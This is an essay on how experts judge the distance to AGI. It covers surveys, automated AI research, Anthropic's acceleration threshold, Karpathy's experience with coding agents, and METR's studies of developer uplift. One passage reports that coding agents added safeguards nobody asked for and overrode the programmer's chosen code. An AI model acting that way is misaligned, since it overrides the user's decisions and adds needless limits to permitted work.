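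The question didn't specify a date or ask for a probability. A respondent who thought scaling had a 20% chance of producing AGI could fairly tick "unlikely", though 20% is a lot for something so important. Another might have given the same answer while expecting a new approach to produce AGI within three years. The answers are evidence that these researchers didn't see a route to AGI in current methods, but only weak evidence of when they expected it.

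The respondents also didn't agree on a better route. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind Simon favoured. Of those who answered on embodiment, 75% agreed that it matters for the future of AI research. According to the AAAI chapter on embodiment, an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video, which is a problem for anyone who expects a world model to come mostly from watching.

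The sceptics' estimate about symbolic techniques looks doubtful now that GPT-6 Astra can solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, unless the programs that a model writes and runs as it works count as symbolic techniques. The sceptics have a better case on the weaknesses that the AAAI panel named, which included long-term planning, continuous learning and a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. GPT-5, released five months after the panel's report, scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

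We may never know whether the 76% were right, because "current AI approaches" has no fixed meaning. Developers have added a lot of training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and they now use models as agents with tools. People will disagree about whether that is a new approach or a scaled-up version of what existed in March 2025. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, still thought in February 2026 that several major breakthroughs were missing, according to a podcast summary in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026).

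### Having AI find the design

A researcher who doesn't know how to design AGI might still think they know how to get it, by building AI systems that do AI research and letting those systems find the design. This approach, AI R&D automation, is an old idea. Darrach reported that researchers at MIT expected that a computer that could program a computer would lead fairly soon to one that could design a computer much more intelligent than itself. After some early success in getting a computer to write programs for chemistry, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg was convinced that the same could be done in any field in the reasonably near future.

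Lederberg was about half a century early, but AI does now write programs in nearly any field. Some companies plan to carry out the rest of the idea. Mowshowitz (2026) examined the document with which the AI company Anthropic offered its shares to the public, and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

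The attraction is easiest to see in the model of random breakthroughs, where nobody knows how much is missing and the expected wait stays at 20 years. Suppose AI speeds up breakthroughs by a constant factor from now on.

| Speed of research | Expected wait for AGI | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 20 years | 22% |
| 2 times | 10 years | 39% |
| 5 times | 4 years | 71% |
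| 10 times | 2 years | 92% |

A researcher could therefore reasonably come to think AGI is close without better understanding what it will take. But the figures in the table hold only if AI speeds up every part of the work. If half the time needed for a breakthrough is spent on experiments that AI can't speed up, doing the other half ten times faster only reduces the total to 55% of what it was. The expected wait is then 11 years, and the chance of AGI within five years is about 37%.

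Whether this meets Yudkowsky's first precondition depends on how general the automated researcher must be. If it only needs to be good at writing code and running experiments, someone who knows how to build it sees a way to AGI with something like current tools. They would be relying on the search to succeed, as Szilard did when he wanted to test all 92 elements. But if finding AGI takes judgement about which problems matter, and that judgement needs most of the abilities of an AGI, building the automated researcher requires solving the original problem first. The IEEE overview's list of what people still do for AI systems (formulating problems, choosing designs, preparing data) more or less describes AI research, so progress in automating research would also weaken the usual objection to scaling.

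### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress set by its safety policy (currently the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company's latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before.

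For the second way, it must be plausible that automated research, and not just extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration. According to the policy, doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling each researcher's productivity.

Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only Mythos 5.2, while the determination was about where the research is going.

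There is good reason to take expected acceleration into account. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. By the time test scores show a faster pace, the research behind the new models is finished. But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with little to check. Anthropic didn't name the future models, or say how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR, a non-profit evaluator that found substantial acceleration in Anthropic's internal data, lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

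The threshold is also much weaker than a claim to know how to build AGI. A company could double its pace and still have no idea how much work remains. In the table above, doubling the pace raises the chance of AGI within five years from 22% to 39%, which is a large increase, but AGI would still be more likely to take longer than that.

### Telling a real route from an imagined one

In mid-1939, physicists had a real route to a chain reaction and could say that they still needed sufficiently pure materials and the right arrangement of uranium and graphite. In 1934, Szilard could say that he needed a suitable element, but he had no idea when anyone would find one. Being able to name the missing parts is therefore a sign that a route is real, but it helps predict when the route will succeed only if one can also measure how much of each is still missing.

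Altman's statement is weak by this standard because it gives no specifics. People who doubt that current methods will work have been more specific about what AGI needs than many of those who say they can build it. Optimists can also use the sceptics' lists as evidence. If models began to store long-term memories as well as people do, that would be progress on a gap critics had identified in advance, which is harder to dismiss than progress the developers chose to advertise.

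A claim to see a route is also more credible if the people making it predict intermediate results and then get them. Simon and Newell deserve credit for making such a prediction about chess, but their ten years ran out in about 1968, and no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Anyone who judged the route by its results should have been less confident in 1970 than in 1957, yet Darrach found researchers asking for only fifteen more years. Scaling has done much better on the measure its proponents chose, prediction error. Anthropic's forecasts might do well too, and outsiders could check them if Anthropic published them once the models they refer to had been released.

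A third test is whether people will bet money on their route to AGI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so it has committed about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. A company would not commit this much to something it privately thought was nonsense. But the spending could pay off if customers keep buying more of the AI that already exists, so it is a bet on demand at least as much as on AGI. Some of the money at risk belongs to investors. In 1970 the Pentagon was paying for most AI research, so being wrong about AGI cost the researchers little of their own money.

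A bet that pays only if AGI arrives by a stated date would be more informative than an announcement. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as AGI, which may be why such bets are less common.

### Incentives and self-selection

Barfield reports that many researchers regard company leaders' claims about AGI as marketing spin. The leaders have reasons to sound confident, since they need money, staff and customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of an AI company would announce that the company knows how to build AGI in 90% of cases where AGI is within five years, and in 60% of cases where it isn't. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is within five years, so it should raise a 20% estimate of that outcome only to about 27%.

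Money can't fully explain overconfidence, because Simon and Minsky were professors with no AI company to sell and were at least as overconfident as anyone today. Some incentives also discourage boasting. Anthropic made its threshold statement in a share prospectus, and a company can be sued for misleading investors in one. Meeting the threshold also means more planned work for the company, such as recording all critical AI development activity and testing models more systematically for misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in the original prospectus and played down the danger. Benjamin Todd scored company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress and found them only slightly too optimistic.

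Self-selection is harder to correct for. Altman writes that he and his colleagues started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible, when most people who noticed them thought they had no chance. People who shared this belief were more likely to join, and those who lost it had a reason to leave. One would therefore expect the company to be full of people who see a route to AGI, even if no route existed.

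The AAAI respondents were not a neutral sample either. Two-thirds of them gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation, and universities mostly can't afford to train the largest models. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, much of their work matters less. The AAAI report also describes how the field learned to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters" brought on by over-promising. That caution is reasonable after the failures of Simon's generation, but it would make academics slow to say that AGI was close even if it were. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the report's chapters, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags the technology by a year or two.

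## Why AI work feels hard or easy to the people who do it

The laboratory heads of 2017 also thought AGI was far off because their own work was so hard. Yudkowsky argued that the work would keep feeling hard no matter how close AGI was, because of what employers pay experts to do.

### Paid to do what is barely possible

Companies pay experts to do things that are only just possible, not things a graduate student could do in a week. Once those things become easy, companies move the experts on to something harder. This keeps the gap between the task and the tools roughly constant, so the work feels about as hard even as the tools improve.

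Suppose we could rank tasks by difficulty from 0 to 100, with AGI at 100, and that researchers always work 5 points above what their tools do easily. When the tools reach 30, the researchers work at 35. When the tools reach 90, they work at 95, and the work feels just as hard even though AGI is now close. They run out of harder tasks only once the tools pass 95. If this is right, the fact that researchers find their work hard is almost no evidence about how close AGI is until near the end, and the work becomes easy too late to serve as a warning.

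But the example only holds if researchers move to harder tasks as fast as their tools improve. If the tools jump from 30 to 40 in a few weeks, someone still working at 35 will find the job easy until they find something harder to do. So the feeling can change long before AGI. That change would show that tools have improved faster than jobs have adjusted, which is evidence about the speed of progress and only indirectly about how far away AGI is. Even leading researchers spend many hours on ordinary programming, which isn't assigned for its difficulty.

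### The five-year comparison

Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years ago the whole research community could do no more with neural networks than one computer science graduate can now do in a week. The most common answer was five. He didn't know the respondents' credentials, but five years sounded right to him as a rule of thumb. He concluded that when researchers can do something at all, they are probably at most a few years from doing it easily. The effort a task takes today is therefore a poor guide to the effort it will take later.

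The cost of training GPT-2, a language model OpenAI trained in 2019, provides a more recent check. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared costs in a January 2026 post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The original training run took a week and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's own program, nanochat, produced a slightly better model in about three hours for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, which is 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 100-fold over five years.

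Nanochat covers every step of building a small imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. Karpathy, who is far more skilled than an ordinary graduate, took a little over a month to write it, but an ordinary graduate can now download it and run it in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore holds up fairly well for GPT-2, but less well for models that were expensive to begin with. If costs fell at the same rate, a training run that cost $5 million in 2021 would cost about $50,000 today, which is cheap for a company but expensive for a student.

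The comparison is also no reason to think AGI is near. It describes how quickly a task becomes easy after someone first manages it, and nobody knows when anyone will first be able to build AGI.

### What Karpathy said, October 2025 to June 2026

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, changed many programmers' daily work in the winter of 2025–26. Karpathy's case is unusually well documented because he posts so much about his work.

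In mid-October 2025 Andrej Karpathy gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. People in the industry had been calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He judged agents by whether you would give them the work of an employee or an intern, and said you wouldn't because they "just don't work". For example, he said they couldn't remember what you told them or use a computer properly.

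Karpathy had just finished nanochat, and agents had been little help. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't want and used outdated commands. He found them "not net useful" overall and preferred a tool that completed lines as he typed. He did use agents for routine code and for a component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, where he had tests to catch mistakes. When Patel suggested that this mattered for forecasts in which AI soon automates AI research, Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were longer, because new AI systems need code that nobody has written before, and models were weak at writing it.

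In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy was still writing about 80% of his code himself, but by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to his January 2026 post, described in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called it the biggest change to how he programmed in about two decades. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Agents had not been good enough to help him write his program nanochat, but by mid-March he had released a system in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training it.

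Fortune (2026) reported that he joined Anthropic in May to start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its basic knowledge. In June he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap".

Karpathy did reverse his opinion of agents as programmers, but his estimate of a decade was for agents that could replace an employee, so The Decoder's description of him as "completely reversing course" is too strong. Willison made this distinction within a day or so of the interview, saying that human-replacement agents were not coming in 2025 but that good coding agents had already arrived. In January, Karpathy also repeated some of his complaints from October, saying that the models made wrong assumptions and built on them, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Still, he had given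 agents' weakness at new code as a reason for his long timelines, so by his own reasoning their improvement should have shortened those timelines somewhat.

Karpathy's job as a whole didn't start to feel easy. In late December, when agents were already writing most of his code, he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" (quoted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026)). He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. He also said that the tools helped him more by letting him take on projects that had not been worth the effort, or that he had not known enough to attempt, than by speeding him up. This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Once writing code became easy, Karpathy moved on to directing agents, checking their work and trying more ambitious things.

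In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, addyo reports that Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, claimed it had written all his code for over two months. Addyo suspects that such changes are larger for new projects than for old ones. A machine-learning researcher's blog post, *Agentic Coding Ascension Notes*, is a counterexample. He used an agent on a long-established program with about 150 issues to deal with, and estimates that agents multiply what he can do by between 10 and 100. However, people's sense of their own speed-up can differ greatly from the measured speed-up.

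### Whether the change came early enough

Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that frontier workers would notice nothing until the very end. Programmers noticed a large change in December 2025, before some careful forecasters moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, and brought its forecasts forward by about a year and a half.

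How much warning the change in December 2025 gave programmers depends on which milestone is meant and whose date is right. If OpenAI's president was right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, they had nine months. If the milestone is an Automated Coder and it arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in that April update, they had two and a half years. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right about a much stricter kind of AGI, they had decades, and anyone who took the change as a sign that AGI was imminent was mistaken.

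Programmers are also likely to feel such a change earlier than most people. Karpathy explained in April 2026 that coding agents had improved so fast partly because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so developers can train models on code by trial and error. Businesses also pay well for coding, so AI companies put more people on it. He pointed out that OpenAI's best coding model could restructure a whole program in an hour while the company's free voice assistant still fumbled very simple questions. An AI researcher who spends most days programming could therefore feel that everything had become easier while AI remained poor at much of what other people do.

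In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) treats Karpathy's change as part of a wider shift among experts. He finds the year's evidence impressive but less decisive than it looks, because models still struggle with messy work such as managing a real shop. He considers how much this weakness matters to be one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

### The mathematicians' survey

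Mathematicians provide a second test, since they too spend their careers on problems that are barely possible to solve. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models could now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help.

That month three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned only a small questionnaire in their own department, as the basis for a letter about the problems AI was causing. The questionnaire spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered anonymously, almost all of them before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

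The most widely reported question was whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 70% said it had fallen and 9% that it had risen, while 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. In Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of those who answered on career prospects expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and 6.9% expected it to make one easier to get.

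Many of them were using AI anyway. Among those who described their use, 85% used it to search the literature, 54% to prove specific results and 13% to generate complete proofs. Yet about 55% of those who rated the experience disliked using AI in their research. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription, and thinks most did so because they feared falling behind.

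The organisers warned that the sample isn't representative because people chose whether to take part. Worried mathematicians were probably more likely to answer, so we can't conclude that 70% of all young mathematicians feel this way.

Even a perfect sample would be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a mathematician's career can suffer long before AI can do everything. Universities hire young mathematicians largely for their published theorems. If AI makes theorems easy to produce, young mathematicians will find it harder to stand out, whether AGI is one year away or thirty. The damage also depends on how universities respond. Etingof and Gerovitch want them to give less weight to papers and more to talks, discussion and oral examination, and if universities did this, the fear might ease without any change in AI. Computers can also check mathematical proofs, as they can check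 code, so mathematics is another field where one would expect AI to do well early.

The survey is better evidence about the second precondition itself. AI had begun to do some of the hardest work in the field, and many of these mathematicians reported that they no longer much wanted to do their jobs. They didn't report that the jobs had become easy, so a laboratory head waiting for the work to stop feeling difficult might not recognise their loss of interest as the same sign.

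### When to trust an expert's intuition

When Patel asked Karpathy why AGI would take ten years and not one or fifty, he cited his 15 years of watching how people's predictions about AI turned out. He said the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". He was open about this being an intuition, but Fortune (2025) reported it as a belief that AGI was "at least a decade away", which sounds much firmer.

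The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions. Klein studied people such as firefighters, who often judge a situation correctly without knowing how, while Kahneman studied the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The expert's surroundings must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn what the cues mean. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts mostly don't, though they may feel just as sure of themselves. Kahneman and Klein added that the same person can have skill at some parts of a job and none at others.

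An AI researcher who changes nanochat's training method learns within hours whether the model got better, and can repeat this hundreds of times a year. It makes sense to trust that researcher's hunch about which experiment to run next. But AGI has never arrived, so nobody has been able to compare a guess with the actual date. Even ordinary ten-year forecasts give little practice, because someone with 15 years in the field can have checked only those they made in the first five.

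The cues are also not very regular. Karpathy recalled two or three occasions in his career when the whole field suddenly looked different. Around 2013 many researchers began training AI to play video games, which looked like a step towards general agents. He now calls that a misstep. He thinks his own project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, was so early that nobody should have been working on it. He learned from this that AI researchers tend to attempt the full thing too soon, which was a fair reason to doubt that 2025 would be the year of agents. That lesson was much less useful for judging how long the wait would be, and he could not have predicted from it that coding agents would begin to work for him within two months.

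### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts feelings about how far away AGI is because his own once misled him. In 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student, AI demonstrations impressed him so much that he left for Silicon Valley. He thought machines must be close to surpassing people at most kinds of thinking. He recalls this in The Blaze, where he writes that AGI will probably not arrive before 2150 and concludes that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain".

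From 2012, Hanson asked experts about something closer to their own experience. The question in his *AI Progress Estimate* is how far their subfield has come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, and whether progress has sped up. He wanted people to judge the subfield as they saw it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than asking when AI will reach human level, because the experts were there for those twenty years. The fit is still imperfect, because nobody has seen AI reach that level.

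Hanson himself estimated that AI based on probability had covered 5–10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Only one subfield on his list, constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling), had already passed human level. A subfield that covers 5% of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 years at the same speed. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress". In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts extrapolated all the answers he had collected by 2017 and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

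The estimate of the years left depends almost entirely on the assumption that progress moves at a constant speed. The table shows the years left if the speed is constant, and if it has been doubling at a steady rate and continues to.

| Distance covered in the last 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 10 years | Speed doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years | 21 years |
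| 10% | 180 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years | 11 years |

If progress continues at a constant speed, an answer of 5% implies a much later date for AGI than an answer of 20%. If the speed doubles every five years, the two dates are only ten years apart, which is well within the error of anyone's guess. So the half of Hanson's question about acceleration was the more important one, and the answers to it changed over time. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists nobody reporting acceleration in 2012 or 2013, but four people reporting it between 2014 and 2016. Three of those four said it had begun within the last five years. Neural networks were taking over the field at the time.

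A larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 asked much the same question without requiring twenty years' experience. Extrapolating from its 107 usable answers gives a median of 36 years from 2020 until human-level AI. The figure was 142 years for the eight people who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield, and 24 years for those with less than ten. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may have seen only the fast part, if most of the progress was recent, or may overrate what they have seen. The survey also asked directly when human-level AI would arrive, and the median answer was again 36 years from 2020. Perhaps the two results agree because respondents drew both answers from the same general feeling, which would make the agreement less reassuring.

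Hanson also asked only about 15 people, most of them in conversation. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests he may have happened on slow subfields or hard-to-impress researchers, or that people may have tended to agree with him, since their answers matched his own. It also considers an explanation in his favour, that people tend to be far too optimistic when asked directly when a project will finish. AGI also may not need every subfield to advance separately. Advances in language models have since carried over to programming, mathematics and much else.

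The constant-speed forecasts have done badly where we can check them. Mitchell's 5% implied nearly four more centuries of work. Yet in the early 2020s, when a critic gave a general-purpose language model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy (if *a* becomes *ab*, what does *z* become?), it got nine right. Cardie's 20% implied that computers would reach human level in natural language in about 2093, but language models can already do most of what researchers in 2013 would have said that required. If speed doubled every five years, the same 20% would have given 2024, which is much closer, but nobody in 2013 had a good reason to assume that rate of doubling.

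## How practitioners' sense of AI's help compares with measurement

Karpathy judged how much AI helped him mainly by how his work felt, as most programmers do. Researchers have rarely checked such feelings against measurements. When they did in 2025, the programmers they studied were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

### The 2025 trial

METR, the non-profit that later examined Anthropic's internal data, ran this experiment with the AI tools of February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source programs and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their program for five years, and it had over a million lines of code.

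Each developer listed real jobs that the program needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for that job. If developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the jobs that suited it, and METR would have been comparing different kinds of job. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

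| Source of the figure | Change in the time a job takes when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took about 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

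The developers were free to work without the AI, so they either didn't notice that it was slowing them down or liked it for some other reason. They knew how long they had worked, because the measured times came from their own records. But nobody did the same job twice, so they could only guess how long a job done with AI would have taken without it. Anyone who reports their uplift (how much faster or more valuable AI makes their work) has to make the same guess.

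The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It was also measured in people who knew their code extremely well, only 44% of whom had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result didn't rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models being useful in this one. The tools tested are now long out of date, but the trial still matters because, as far as METR knew in 2026, no other study had compared people's beliefs about their uplift with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

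### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they didn't trust the results, mainly because more and more developers were refusing to work without AI.

METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time a job took by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so both results are compatible with AI having no effect.

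The refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to one hour each, halving the total from 100 hours to 50. If the developer holds back the five jobs that AI speeds up most, METR measures only a 10% saving, because each remaining job falls from ten hours to nine. METR loses the same kind of evidence when the people who benefit most from AI decline to take part.

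This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which jobs AI helps with most. The first trial doesn't rule this out, because people can overestimate AI's help on every job and still rank the jobs correctly. A more serious problem is that some developers may have refused to work without AI because it was less comfortable. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and another just really liked using AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

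METR concluded that its estimate is probably a lower bound and that developers were likely getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The refusals seemed to affect a minority of developers and jobs, which limits the error, but that minority included the heaviest users, whose gains from AI matter most for forecasting. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each job took. One finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI.

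### Why speed overstates value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked separately about speed and value, which people easily confuse. Speed refers to how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value to how much more useful work a person now produces.

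METR asked about value in three ways. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for the speed question.

The gap arises because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on important work and can now do the same work in 20 hours. The researcher spends the other 20 hours building charts and tidying old code, which would have taken 80 hours by hand. The whole week's output would have taken 120 hours by hand, so the speed-up is 3x. But if the charts and tidying are only as useful as 20 hours of the original important work, the week's value has risen from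 40 hours of that work to 60, or 1.5x. Counting the 80 hours as saved is misleading because nobody would have spent them on those tasks without AI. The speed-up can also understate the gain in value, when AI lets someone do important work they couldn't have done at all.

Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an employer gets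 most of the benefit of an employee's extra work.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that these figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also thought that 27% of the work they did with Claude, or about a sixth of all their work, would not have been done otherwise. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

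Anthropic compared its staff's 50% estimate with a 67% rise in the number of code changes each engineer completed per day when the company adopted its coding agent. The rise only partly supports the estimate, because AI can lead people to split the same work into more changes. Becker and colleagues deliberately avoided such measures for this reason. Anthropic acknowledged that the staff's answers weren't anonymous and that they may have exaggerated how much the company's own product helped them.

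Anthropic published later surveys in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a survey of fewer than 20 people. This is apparently the survey quoted in *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, in which heavy users' estimates of their uplift had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. The gap implies that a few people gave very high answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, Anthropic reported about 4x from a poll of 130 people on Slack, the company's internal chat.

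In October 2026, staff voted in further Slack polls by clicking emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, on average, they thought the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

| Survey | People asked | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Gain in productivity from Claude | 1.5x on average (1.2x a year earlier, from memory) |
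| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, apparently all heavy users | Own uplift | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 11 at first answered "unlikely", 15 after follow-up |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 staff, on Slack | Productivity uplift | About 4x |
| October 2026 | Staff who voted on Slack | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | About 12x on average |

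The answers rise steeply, but the respondents and the questions changed along with the models. A heavy user in a small survey would probably have given a higher number than the average engineer using the same model. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "productivity" meant speed or value.

### From faster tasks to faster AI progress

AI can speed up a task by more than it raises the productivity of the person doing it, and it can raise the productivity of a company's staff by more than it speeds up the company's AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding, and AI triples the speed of coding. The coding now takes a sixth of a week and the other work still takes half, so the researcher finishes a week's work in two-thirds of a week and is 1.5 times as productive.

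AI research speeds up by even less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a simple formula. If AI makes all staff *L* times as fast and the computing power for experiments grows by a factor of *C*, research goes about *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast. With unchanged computing power, staff who are 1.5 times as fast produce research about 1.25 times as fast. Redwood also assumes that research provides two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, provide the rest. In this example, a threefold speed-up in coding therefore makes AI progress about 17% faster (2/3 × 1.25 + 1/3 ≈ 1.17).

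Redwood used the formula to examine the 4x figure for Mythos Preview. It took the claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. It is worth much more than hiring four times as many people, because large groups have to coordinate and some work has to be done in order. It is also worth much more than doing this week's tasks four times as fast, because many of those tasks may be ones that nobody would have bothered with before.

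| Staff work this many times as fast | Research speeds up by | AI progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Redwood's guess for Anthropic at the time) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 4x (the Mythos Preview figure, taken literally) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 12x (the October polls, taken literally) | 3.9x | 2.9x |
| 40x | 7.6x | 5.4x |

Redwood's author thought a true 4x very unlikely and believed well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5x. If 4x were true, he would have cut his median estimate of the wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. He complained that Anthropic had published almost no details of the survey, such as the question asked or how long people spent on it, even though it was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos sped up research.

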